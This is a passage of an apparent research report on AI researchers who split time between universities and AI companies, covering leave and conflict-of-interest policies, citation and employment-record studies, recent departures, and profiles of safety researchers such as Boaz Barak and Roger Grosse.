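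The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025) allows leave for one year at a time, renewable "but not indefinitely". The university may approve leave for work elsewhere if it will improve the professor's contribution after returning. If Joey Gonzalez is right that most of his Berkeley colleagues at AI laboratories won't come back, many of these leaves will not serve that purpose, although nobody could have known this for certain when the leaves were approved.

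Leave also affects students differently than a dual appointment does. Harvard University's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) strongly recommends that professors who spend a year or more at a company in a related field hand their grants to a colleague and stop mentoring Harvard students, because the company and the university might both claim a student's invention. Mentoring can continue if there is a compelling reason and the parties agree on ownership. A student therefore usually has to find a new adviser. This is disruptive, but an adviser who is on campus all week may well be better for the student than the original adviser would be one day a week.

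Leave of a year or two is too short for some company jobs, such as starting a laboratory. Morrisett and colleagues found that some departments had responded by offering permanently part-time posts, or untenured positions for professors who stayed at companies indefinitely. Both arrangements make long dual appointments possible, and at some universities professors who hold them are also subject to the lighter reporting rules.

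### Enforcement

All of these rules depend heavily on professors' own reports. MIT doesn't ask how many hours or days they spend on outside work, so its records would make it hard to tell whether somebody had gone over 20%. It asks professors to disclose a new engagement within 30 days of starting, although the department head should have reviewed it beforehand. No MIT office may review or negotiate the contract itself. At the University of Toronto, a professor asking for approval has to state the type of client but not its name. The department chair can demand the name only in exceptional circumstances and with the provost's consent. A chair could therefore approve work for "a technology company" without knowing that the professor's students were testing that company's models.

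Since 2025, Stanford has required professors to give an outside employer a set of terms before signing a contract. Under these terms, the company may not restrict the professor's Stanford publications, and Stanford's policies come first in any conflict. But the company can acknowledge receipt instead of signing, and it is unclear how firmly that would bind it. The terms also don't stop the company from blocking papers based on the professor's work for the company. Faculty rules and company employment contracts may even require opposite things. Morrisett and colleagues found that the two often clashed, especially over disclosure.

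Universities can impose serious penalties. Stanford can reclaim salary for excess consulting days, and MIT can dismiss a professor. The policies don't show how often anyone has faced these penalties or how many requests deans have refused. Few recorded violations at a university could mean that professors follow the rules or that the university doesn't check.

Measuring harm to students would require different evidence, such as whether students of dual appointees take longer to graduate or change topic more often than similar students in the same department. Universities already hold much of this information in their disclosure files and student records. But Stanford and the University of Toronto generally keep professors' disclosures confidential from outsiders, so an independent researcher can't easily match them to student records.

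## What publication records show about dual-affiliated researchers

Papers are much easier to study than universities' disclosure files, because authors list their employers on each paper and databases record who cites it. Yue used these public records to compare papers the same people published with company teams to those they published with university teams. The results come from a draft dated October 2023, and Yue (2024) still listed the study as in preparation for submission to *Management Science* in a CV from August 2024.

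### Who is in the sample

Yue started with 82,359 papers from leading AI conferences, taken from the publication database Scopus, then gathered their authors' other publications. The 3,965 authors with a dual affiliation on at least one paper made up the sample. For each author, Yue kept the papers from every year in which that author had a dual affiliation, including papers on which the author named only one employer. Yue left out papers with more than ten authors because it is hard to attribute them to any one person.

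The 77,847 publication records each pair one dual-affiliated researcher with one paper. A paper with two dual-affiliated authors appears twice, so the records cover about 62,000 different papers.

Most of these researchers were well established. Half had been publishing since 2002 or earlier, and the typical researcher's most successful paper had 107 citations within five years. But most had a dual affiliation in only one year, and the median researcher had it on only one paper, which is a poor match for a long dual appointment like Yann LeCun's. The sample probably includes other arrangements as well as dual appointments, because someone who spent a sabbatical at a company or changed jobs while a paper was under review could also have listed two employers once. One researcher, however, had a dual affiliation in 24 different years, and people like this contribute far more records than the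 rest.

### Comparing one person's papers

Yue illustrates the method with Joelle Pineau's work at McGill and Facebook. In 2018 Pineau and colleagues from industry published "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", about training AI systems through rewards. That year she also published papers with only university co-authors, on adapting cancer treatment in mice, controlling a smart wheelchair, and ethical problems in dialogue systems. The method compares the citations of the two groups of papers. Pineau's talent and reputation can't explain a difference in citations, because she wrote all the papers in the same year.

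Her 2018 papers are only an illustration. Yue counted citations over five years, so the citation results use only the 47,411 records of papers published before 2018.

Few papers are entirely corporate or entirely academic, so Yue gave each a score from 0 to 1 for company involvement. An author who lists only a company counts as 1, one who lists only a university counts as 0, and one who lists one of each counts as 0.5. The paper's score is its authors' average. If a dual-affiliated professor writes a paper with three Google engineers, it scores 0.875. If the same professor writes one with three PhD students, it scores 0.125, or 0 if the professor lists only the university. Yue also adjusted for the university involved and for the team's size and experience.

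The main estimates compare a score of 0 with a score of 1. In the sample, 56% of records scored 0 and only 5% scored 1, so this difference is larger than most dual-affiliated researchers would see between their own papers.

### How much selection explains

Before any adjustment, papers with company involvement have far more citations. The gap is much smaller among dual-affiliated researchers.

| Papers compared | Average citations in five years, without company involvement | With company involvement | Difference |
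|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI conferences | 38 | 115 | 77, or 202% |
| Dual-affiliated researchers, in the years when they had both affiliations | 24 | 41 | 17, or 71% |

The gain shrank again, to between 12% and 44%, when Yue compared only papers by the same researcher in the same year and added the other controls. These figures use field-weighted citations, which divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A score of 1 is average, and the papers in the sample averaged 3.

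The range is wide because Yue used several statistical models. A simple comparison of averages gave 27%. A model designed for counts, which is sensitive to a few very successful papers, gave 44%. The 12% comes from a model that takes logarithms to reduce the influence of those papers. This figure somewhat understates the gain for ordinary papers, because Yue added one to every score before taking the logarithm. For a paper with an average score of 1, the same estimate implies a gain of about 27%.

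Most of the threefold gap at the top conferences is therefore probably a selection effect, meaning that companies hire people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Part of the drop, however, occurs because the dual-affiliated sample also includes papers from journals and less prominent conferences, where citations are lower.

Studies of researchers who move to companies also point to selection. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) followed 60,701 AI researchers, about 8% of whom moved from universities to industry. Those who moved had the most publications and the highest citation averages. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, reports results from a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were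 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) also found that company papers had more impact, but left open how much of this was due to hiring successful academics. Yue's comparison answers this well for dual-affiliated researchers, but not for people who have only worked at one kind of institution.

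When Yue also controls for where each paper appeared, the remaining gain falls from about 12% to about 6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gain may still be real. If a company's data and engineers make a paper good enough for a better conference, comparing it only with other papers at that conference hides part of the benefit. But the company's name may also help a paper get accepted, or researchers may send their company work to more prominent places. The data can't separate these explanations.

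### Rare successes and large companies

The gain was greatest among the most successful papers. In the whole sample, 1.21% of records ranked in the top 1% by citations (ties and double counting account for the excess). Full company involvement raised a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% by 0.77 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds. It raised the chance of being in the top 5% by 54%, but the chance of being in the top half by only 11%. Unlike the average gain, the effect on the top 1% didn't shrink when Yue controlled for where the paper appeared.

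Yue's model of company resources predicts this pattern. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar one in natural language processing research. Meta's papers had an average of 114 citations but a median of 20, because a few were cited far more than the rest. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that companies have more isolated hits, while university research is steadier.

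The gain was also larger at companies with more research activity. It was about 14% at a company with average activity and rose by about 20 percentage points for each standard deviation above that. Google's figure was roughly 30%, but more than 20 companies contributed to the overall gain, including Tencent and Baidu. The gain was mostly limited to large technology companies and did not extend to firms such as Siemens and Motorola.

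Yue reads this as evidence that company resources improve research, but measured those resources by how much each company published that year, not by its computers, data or engineers. A company that publishes hundreds of papers also employs hundreds of people who may cite their colleagues. Full company involvement increased citations from papers with substantial company authorship by 61% and citations from other papers by 11%.

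*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that company teams disproportionately cite other company teams, which it calls an "industry bubble". In Yue's data, university researchers also cited the company papers more, so the citation gain doesn't come only from companies citing themselves. But some of the gain probably reflects a larger audience rather than better science.

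### Less medicine, more computing

Company involvement also made a paper 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science, 1.7 points more likely to be in engineering, and about one point more likely to be in the arts and humanities. The arts and humanities increase occurred because Scopus files many language-processing publications there.

Publication rates fell by 2.6 percentage points in medicine, 2.3 in biochemistry and 0.7 in physics. These drops look small because few AI researchers publish in those subjects. Relative to the usual rate, publication fell by 53% in medicine, 74% in biochemistry and 10% in physics. Scopus assigns subjects to whole journals and conferences, but Yue found the same general shift with a system that classifies each paper separately.

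Pineau's papers fit this pattern, with her work involving mice and a wheelchair on the university side. They also show why the pattern is hard to interpret. Facebook may have steered her away from medicine, or she may have kept her medical projects for McGill. In the first case, society might lose medical research when a professor takes a company post. In the second, the professor might do as much medical research as before during their university time.

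Yue concludes that company involvement strongly affects what researchers work on. That is true of the papers they write with the company, but the comparison covers only years in which the researcher had both affiliations, so it can't show whether the researcher's total output in medicine fell. Testing that would require following the same people from before they joined the company and comparing them with similar colleagues who never did.

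### Problems with the comparison

Yue calls the main result a "conditional correlation" rather than a treatment effect, mainly because researchers choose which ideas to take to which employer. One check for this sorting used only papers written with earlier collaborators, assuming that long-term collaborators are less likely to have come together for one promising idea. The estimate fell from 12.5% to 10.8% when at least one co-author was an earlier collaborator, to 8.0% when at least half were, and to 6.0% when all were. The last estimate was no longer statistically significant. Although the strictest version halves the estimate, the samples also get smaller at each step, so this is weak evidence of sorting.

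Work in one post can also affect papers from the other, as when a professor learns something at Google and uses it in a university project. Yue argues that such exchanges could plausibly only improve university papers, and that the true benefit of company involvement is therefore larger than the estimate.

Yue's method does not account for conflict of commitment. If a professor spends four days a week at the company, the university papers may get less attention and turn out worse. The gap between the company papers and the university papers would then grow even if the company added nothing, and Yue's method would count that growth as a benefit of company work. Comparing individual papers doesn't remove this problem, because two papers can receive very different amounts of care.

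Papers with only university authors may also have used company money. Abdalla and colleagues examined the CVs of 681 authors from a leading language-processing conference in 2022. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received company funding, as had 72% of those in the United States. If that money improves research, Yue's comparison understates what companies contribute overall, though it still measures what a company team adds beyond funding.

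The size of the gain also depends on how one defines company involvement. When Yue compared papers with any company affiliation to papers with none, the gain was about 6%, roughly half the main estimate. When only the dual-affiliated researcher's own listed employers counted, it was about 11%. The gain was positive in every version, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

None of these checks can include work that a company withheld. Yue thinks unpublished papers are unlikely to explain the citation gain, since a company would probably block a paper for its commercial value, not for poor science. This is a reasonable argument about citations, but it also means that a company may well block good science, so publications may not show everything a researcher found.

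Publication records could be missing a large amount of work. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found that researchers publish less after moving to top firms, and they estimate that this reduces the public total by about 1,000 AI papers a year. Their result is about moves, not dual affiliation, and researchers may also publish less because they are building products instead of writing papers.

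### Mixed teams and full moves

Teams that combine company and university staff publish far more papers than dual-affiliated researchers do. Liang and colleagues compared these mixed teams with purely academic and purely company teams, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Mixed teams had the most citations, followed by company teams and then academic teams. Mixed teams' lead over company teams shrank but did not disappear after adjustment for team size, seniority, year and field.

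Academic teams scored higher on novelty than company teams. Liang and colleagues count a paper as more novel if it cites unusual combinations of earlier work. In 2020, the median score of academic teams on one such measure was 2.8 times that of company teams. Papers by mixed teams tended to be highly cited and conventional when company researchers were the first and last authors, who usually lead a project, and more novel but less cited when academics led.

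This agrees fairly well with Yue's findings on subjects. One of the papers that Liang and colleagues describe as highly unusual applied neural networks to chest X-rays, a kind of work that dual-affiliated researchers did less often with company teams. A novelty measure based on unusual combinations will tend to give higher scores to research that joins computing to another discipline. Company work may therefore score lower on novelty partly because less of it is about medicine.

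But Liang and colleagues say little about dual-affiliated people. On mixed-team papers, the first or last author had both affiliations in only 1,277 of 29,131 cases, or about 4%. They counted these authors as academics, and leaving them out made no real difference to the results. They also compare different people, so they rely on statistical adjustments for seniority and past success, while Yue can compare the same person under different conditions.

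Lei, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a narrower study of information retrieval, the field behind search engines. They found that collaboration between universities and companies made papers more efficient at attracting citations and made the two sides' topics more alike.

Full moves to industry seem to give a different result. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they leave a university for industry. The decline in novelty fits the findings on company teams, but the decline in impact seems to contradict Yue, who found more citations for company work.

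Timing may explain part of the difference. According to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, the 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose at first after a move. An early rise and a later decline could both be real. Most of the researchers in Yue's study had a dual affiliation for a single year, so the study may mostly capture the early period, when researchers arrive with good ideas and gain the computers to try them.

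The two studies also use different baselines. Yue compares company papers with university papers from the same year, while the study of moves compares a researcher's later work with their earlier work. Companies tend to hire people who have just been very successful, and few people can repeat their greatest success, so some decline would be likely even if they had stayed at the university. A researcher who leaves the university completely also loses PhD students and the freedom to choose projects, which a dual appointee keeps for part of the week. The decline after full moves therefore shouldn't be used as evidence against dual appointments, nor Yue's gain as evidence that leaving a university is good for research.

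### How common company authors are

Two studies have counted how many language processing papers have at least one company author. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of papers from 2000 to 2024 did, but the share rose late in that period. It stayed below 25% each year from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, 35% of papers at EMNLP, a leading conference, had a company author, compared with 18% at workshops.

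Only 2.68% of all papers had only company authors, so about nine in ten papers with company involvement also had ties to a university or another non-commercial institution. The count of papers with company involvement includes those by teams of company and non-company researchers, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from professors who also worked for companies.

Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers and found that the share with a company author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg found 36% for 2022. The main reason for the difference is probably that Abdalla and colleagues searched only for the 100 largest technology companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and most start-ups. Bosten and Kleinberg searched for company names and for general signs of a business, such as "Ltd" or "GmbH".

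The CVs that Abdalla and colleagues collected suggest that the higher figure is closer to the truth. They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 conference, and 30% of those authors worked for a company. Unless many had changed jobs since writing their papers, roughly 30% or more of the papers must have had a company author. The automatic search found only 20% at the same conference in 2019 to 2021. Both studies found that the share grew quickly after about 2017, and neither measured the papers' quality or honesty.

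### Applying the results to safety research today

Yue's citation results end with papers from 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google, IBM and Microsoft appear most often in the data. OpenAI is not among the 25 most frequent companies, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Citation studies always lag because citations take years to accumulate. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a blog post about 399,881 AI papers, uses data from May 2026, but its five-year citation counts are complete only through part of 2021.

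The gain may be larger now. When Yue used only papers published after 2010, the estimate rose from 12.5% to 19.3%. Universities have fallen further behind in computing power since then, so a company's resources should add even more. But companies have also become more secretive, and papers that are never published receive no citations. Published company papers therefore probably have a bigger advantage than before, but represent less of what their authors found.

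The subject labels are too broad to be of much use for studying safety research. Scopus would file papers on detecting deception in a language model and on making the same model cheaper to run both under computer science. A professor could switch from the first topic to the second after joining a company, and Yue's data would show no change of subject.

Citation counts may also miss useful safety work, such as failed attempts to reproduce a published method. The gains Yue reports are greatest for rare, highly cited papers, and provide little evidence about whether this kind of routine checking gets done. But the extra attention from other companies may matter more in safety than in other fields, because the companies that build the models have to adopt the methods.

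Yue's design could still be useful here with a different outcome measure. For safety researchers with both affiliations, someone could compare how often their company and university papers from the same year report a fault in the employer's own models. Two groups of papers with the same number of citations could differ greatly on this. The sample would be small, and if the company papers reported fewer faults, either publication review or the researchers' own choice of projects could explain it.

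## What employment records show about second jobs and departures

Researchers who join a company and stop publishing drop out of publication records even if they are still doing research, but their employer still reports their pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used such pay records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021.

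The study linked researchers to their employment records in three steps. It first searched US Census Bureau files for people with each researcher's name who lived within about 50 miles of the institution on the paper. It then found the institution in the bureau's register of employers. Because many people share a name, it kept the person whose pay records showed a job at that institution within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63% of author-paper pairs. One published paper is enough to identify a researcher, and the pay records then show later jobs whether or not the person publishes again. The search could miss a professor who lives near a company in California but lists only a distant university on papers.

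The study counts anyone who published mainly in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision, as an AI researcher. That includes PhD students and adjunct lecturers on a university payroll as well as professors, which affects nearly every figure.

### Second jobs

Akcigit and colleagues counted how many researchers whose best-paid job was at a university also had a job outside higher education. They compared the years before and after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

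| Group | With a second job, 2001–2016 | With a second job, 2017–2021 | Share of income from it, 2001–2016 | Share of income from it, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 9.9% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Researchers in all fields | 9.4% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All academic workers | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The share of AI researchers with a second job rose by only 1.6 percentage points, and the figures outside AI changed even less. AI researchers were still less likely than academic workers in general to have a second job.

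However, their second jobs paid far better. Dividing the income share by the job share gives the average pay of a second job relative to the group's average total income, which after 2017 was about 66% for AI researchers and 29% for all academic workers. The AI figure was about 64% before 2017, so the extra income came mostly from more people having second jobs, not from higher pay per job.

The true figures are higher, because the records leave out most consulting. US companies report contractors' fees on different tax forms from wages, and the forms for fees don't go to the state unemployment insurance offices that supply the data. A professor who advises a company as a contractor therefore appears to have only one job.

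This gap could also distort the trend. A professor who switched from consulting to one of the one-day-a-week employee contracts that Morrisett and colleagues described would enter the count even if the work stayed the same. Such switches may account for some of the rise after 2017.

A second job could also be at a hospital, a bank or the professor's own start-up, or it could be a PhD student's weekend job. The published figures don't separate these employers from AI companies, so they can't show how many professors had a post at a frontier developer.

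Classifying people by their best-paid job causes a larger problem for studying dual appointments. If a university pays a professor $200,000 and a company pays the same person $150,000 for part-time work, the study counts an academic with a second job. If the company pays $600,000 instead, the study counts an industry worker, and the table omits the university post. Yann LeCun was probably in the second group during his years at Facebook. The table therefore covers only dual appointments in which the university pays more, and the study counts the others as departures, even if the professor is still supervising students.

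### Pay and yearly exits

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Both sectors grew over that period, universities from about 3,800 AI researchers to 12,000 and industry from about 3,500 to 22,500. "Industry" here means everything outside higher education, including hospitals, which attracted many of the older researchers who left universities.

Pay rose fastest for the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between industry and universities was much smaller for most people. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities.

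The classification probably widens the pay gap at the top, since professors who earn more from a company than from their university are counted in industry. But the industry figure leaves out unexercised stock options and gains on shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company. Pay offers since 2021 have been far higher. Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*.

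The share of AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. In 2021, 6.6% of those under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. Companies usually offer dual appointments to established professors, most of whom are in the older group, where departures were rare.

Many of the younger leavers were probably never professors. A PhD student who publishes a paper while on the university payroll, then graduates and joins Google, counts as an exit. A separate count of professors suggests that many exits are of this kind. According to *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026), the finance researchers Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 211 AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. An exit rate of 3.4% among 12,000 university researchers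 would be about 400 people a year. The two studies differ in years and coverage, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the people who left were still in industry within five years. This is the best available evidence on returns, and it is consistent with a fair amount of movement back to universities. However, some of the other 30% may have moved abroad, retired or started working for themselves, and the study gives no separate figure for people who took another university job. It also does not report returns for professors alone, so its figures do not distinguish a postdoctoral researcher who becomes an assistant professor after two years in industry from a tenured professor who comes back from leave.

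### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues measured what happens to researchers' output when they leave for industry by comparing them with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison removes differences between people who move and people who stay. They also used a statistical model to compare people of the same age in the same field and year, and tracked each person from before the move until three years after it.

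After researchers left universities for companies, the number of papers they published each year fell relative to researchers who changed universities. The drop was about 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 64% after three. A gradual fall makes sense because a paper can take a year or more to appear, so some of the papers from the first year at a company were probably university work.

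Patents rose by 530% over the same period, but leavers had averaged only 0.06 patents a year before moving, compared with 2.09 papers. Given those averages, the estimates imply about 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year, or roughly four papers lost for each patent gained. Patents also make inventions public, but the lost papers probably matter more for safety research than the added patents, because a company has little reason to patent the finding that its model deceives testers.

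The two groups had similar trends before they moved, which makes the comparison more credible, but they differed in other ways. The people who moved between universities published 3.39 papers a year, compared with 2.09 for the leavers. The reported averages also imply that leavers earned about $57,000 a year around two years before the move, while the others earned about $90,000. The lower salary is more typical of a postdoctoral researcher than of a professor. Some leavers may also have gone to industry because they had lost interest in writing papers, in which case they would have published less even if they had stayed at a university.

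The study doesn't measure how a short leave affects output, because leavers had to spend four years in a row outside universities to be included. A professor who took two years of leave and returned would not be in the sample. However, someone with a dual appointment could be counted as a leaver for as long as the company paid them more than the university did. Papers they wrote during their university time would then count as papers written after leaving, so output may have fallen by even more than 64% among people who left completely.

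Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work became less novel after a move, but they used publication records, which cover only the papers people still write. Employment records show that the chance of publishing anything in a given year also fell after a move, by 30 percentage points from 65%.

### Departures in 2026

The census data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The only sources for later years are journalists' counts and lists of names, which often mix leaves of absence with resignations.

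A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. The count covers people working there at one time, so it doesn't show how many left their universities in a given year. It also counts a professor on a one-year leave the same as one who resigned a decade ago, and it might include people who still teach part-time.

In July, The Information reported that departures had accelerated this year and named several professors who had joined leading laboratories. 张's Chinese summary lists four of them and describes only Rahul Jain as on leave. It gives no clear terms for Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, who joined Meta, or for the physicist Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic, so it would be wrong to count all four as resignations.

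Companies are also hiring professors outside computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a July Washington Post article, reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia since May. The professors will study AI's effect on jobs and write for decision-makers in government and business. The article also mentions Ronnie Chatterji, an economist on leave from Duke University. According to The News International, the dean of Stanford's business school said the attractions were computing power, data and possible stock market listings.

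Leave is supposed to help universities too. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley described to The Information an ideal cycle in which academics gain technical experience at a company and then bring it back to their students. He expects most colleagues on leave never to return, which would break the cycle. But this is one professor's forecast, and many of those colleagues have not yet reached the deadline for deciding.

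The 70% figure offers him little support because it is a poor guide to how many professors will return from leaves that began in 2026. It covers everyone who left between 2001 and 2021. Most of them also stayed in industry, but they included graduating students, who had no post to return to. Professors on leave have a guaranteed job waiting, which should make them more likely to come back. On the other hand, the differences in pay and computing power between companies and universities are larger now than they were for most of that period.

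### What universities lose

Gofman and Jin report that after AI professors left a university, its students went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities or specialized in deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI.

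Start-ups are one measure of what students learn, and they are convenient because founders and funding are easy to trace. If the explanation is right, the same loss of knowledge would affect students who might have gone into safety research. A dual appointment could prevent some of that loss, but only if the professor keeps teaching, which Joelle Pineau reportedly did not do.

Long university careers have also mattered for open-source software. Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, argues that researchers must stay at a university long enough to build a project in the open and hand it to a foundation before commercial pressure takes over. The Berkeley laboratories that produced Spark and Ray, two widely used tools for running large computing jobs, planned over five years. One of Koyejo's PhD students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, an open AI model, according to 张. Jennifer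 Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries that departures to companies with closed models will weaken open AI in the West. That would directly affect safety researchers outside companies, who depend on open models for much of their work.

The share of new AI PhDs who go into academia has also fallen. In 2011, 40.9% went to industry and 41.6% to academia. By 2022 the figures were 70.7% and 20%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which 爱范儿 cites. Departure rates among professors exclude the many graduates who never take a university job, so a falling rate would not necessarily mean that universities were recovering.

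### How concentrated the talent is

Departures from universities concentrate talent most when researchers join one of a few powerful companies. Among researchers under 40, the share moving each year to large, established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards companies with the data and computers to use the transformer.

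In the census figures, an established firm has at least 1,000 employees and has been in business for at least 20 years. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so a graduate who joined it in 2016 would have counted as going to a younger firm, and one who joined in 2019 as going to an established one. This may explain part of the rise. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all under 20 years old when the data ended, so moves to these three frontier developers are counted among moves to younger firms, which stayed flat. The figures support a general shift to large companies, but they can't show how many people went to the companies that matter most for safety research.

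People also move between AI companies. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts protein structures, and nearly a quarter of its full-time core authors left Google over the past year, according to 爱范儿. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for that work, went to Anthropic. Such moves spread knowledge among competitors but keep it within a small group of employers.

*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar (Frazier, 2026), calls this group the "Silicon Tower". Both have seen colleagues leave their universities, Stanford and Texas, for AI companies. They argue that company staff use models months ahead of those available to the public, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. This early access is also an argument for some kind of part-time arrangement, though Frazier and Chandar chose to stay out.

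### Whether a second job delays or hastens departure

A part-time company post could keep a professor who would otherwise resign from the university. It could also introduce a professor who was happy there to colleagues, computers and pay that make a full move more attractive. Second jobs and departures from universities both rose among AI researchers in the late 2010s, which is consistent with either account. Both would also have risen if companies wanted more part-time and full-time AI researchers and neither arrangement affected the other.

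Comparing departure rates could easily mislead, because companies offer posts to the professors they most want, who may be more likely to leave anyway. Suppose that 20% of professors with a company post leave within five years, compared with 5% of those without one. If 40% of the professors with posts would have left had the university forbidden part-time work, dual appointments would have halved departures from that group. If only 10% would have left, dual appointments would have doubled them.

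Researchers could already answer part of the question with the linked census data. For each person who moved to a company, the pay records should show whether that company was already their second employer. If most professors who leave have never worked part-time for their new employer, dual appointments can't be the usual route out. Researchers could also use the records to define departure better, based on when the university stops paying someone instead of when a company starts paying more. Akcigit and colleagues published neither result.

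Fully separating the two accounts would require a group of similar professors who were kept from part-time posts by something unrelated to their own plans. Changes in university rules might provide one. If one university stopped allowing part-time company jobs and a comparable one continued to, researchers could follow the AI professors at both. Changes in company policy could also work. If Anasse Bari is right that AI laboratories have offered fewer dual appointments since ChatGPT, more of the professors who once would have split their week should now either be on full leave or have turned the companies down, and universities know which of the two each professor chose.

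Pay records alone cannot distinguish unpaid leave from resignation until the professor comes back. Researchers would also need each university's leave records, including the agreed return date and what happened then. For professors who began a two-year leave in the summer of 2026, that date will be in 2028.

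## Safety researchers who have held both posts

Pay records can show that a professor has a second job, but biographies, course pages and papers give a closer view of what the job lets the professor study and what happens to the students. The table covers six well-known researchers who kept a university title while working for a frontier developer. Three have held dual appointments and the other three went on leave.

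| Researcher | University | Company | Arrangement | University work during the company post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI, since January 2024 | Dual appointment, part-time at both since autumn 2025 | Teaching, existing students, administration | Continuing |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic, since about 2023 | Sabbatical at first, then a dual appointment | Teaching and research | Continuing |
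| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic, June 2023 to October 2024 | Industrial leave | Some papers unrelated to the company | Returned to Toronto |
| Samuel Bowman | New York University (NYU) | Anthropic, since 2022 | Industrial leave | Existing students and a research group, until 2024 | Still on leave |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind, since about the start of 2024 | Industrial leave | A few students still in her lab when the leave began | On leave |
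| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto | Google, 2013 to 2023 | Dual appointment | Part of his time | Left Google |

Cases like these can show that something is possible, such as returning from leave, but not how often it happens. They favour prominent people, who have detailed biographies online and attract journalists. Someone who quietly left a company post after six months would probably not appear. Three of the six are also from the University of Toronto, whose rules set no fixed maximum for outside work.

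Nobody can observe how the same career would have gone without the company post, either. Duvenaud went from the university to Anthropic and back, but apart from his first few months as a professor, there is almost no purely academic period to compare with his time at Anthropic. His CV lists at least one outside company role in every month from November 2016 to April 2026, including advising the AI company Cohere and co-founding a drug-design business.

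### Barak and Grosse: two posts at once

Boaz Barak became known for his work in theoretical computer science, including cryptography. He joined OpenAI's technical staff in January 2024, according to his CV, and since autumn 2025 he has worked part-time at both OpenAI and Harvard. His website doesn't specify how he divides his time between them.

When Barak announced the new arrangement, he listed four students and two postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and wrote that he wasn't looking for new ones to advise alone, though he was open to co-advising. The complaints that Morrisett and colleagues heard concerned students who already had an adviser. A professor who stops recruiting avoids those complaints, but colleagues then have to take on more students or the department trains fewer. On the other hand, Harvard lists Barak as co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring, the kind of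 service work that critics expected dual appointees to leave to others.

Barak is on OpenAI's alignment team, which researches how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He knows the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, well enough to think about how to revise it. OpenAI publishes the document, so any academic can criticise it, but very few can help change it.

Roger Grosse started at Anthropic on a sabbatical, according to *What Now?*, a University of Toronto page about a podcast on AI safety. He told the podcast's hosts that working on AI systems while investigating their safety was a "difficult needle to thread". His university page now lists him as an associate professor at Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Grosse's leave turned into a dual appointment, whereas Joey Gonzalez predicted that most of his Berkeley colleagues' leaves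 would become permanent.

Unlike Joelle Pineau, Grosse works on much the same problem in both posts. His job at Anthropic focuses on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, which is also the first research interest listed on his Toronto page. This overlap makes good scientific sense, but it would be hard to get approved under a rule like MIT's, which keeps company and university work separate. Grosse also has safety research funding from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that made him a senior fellow in 2024 for an alignment project, so his university work on safety need not depend on Anthropic's support.

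### Leaves of different lengths

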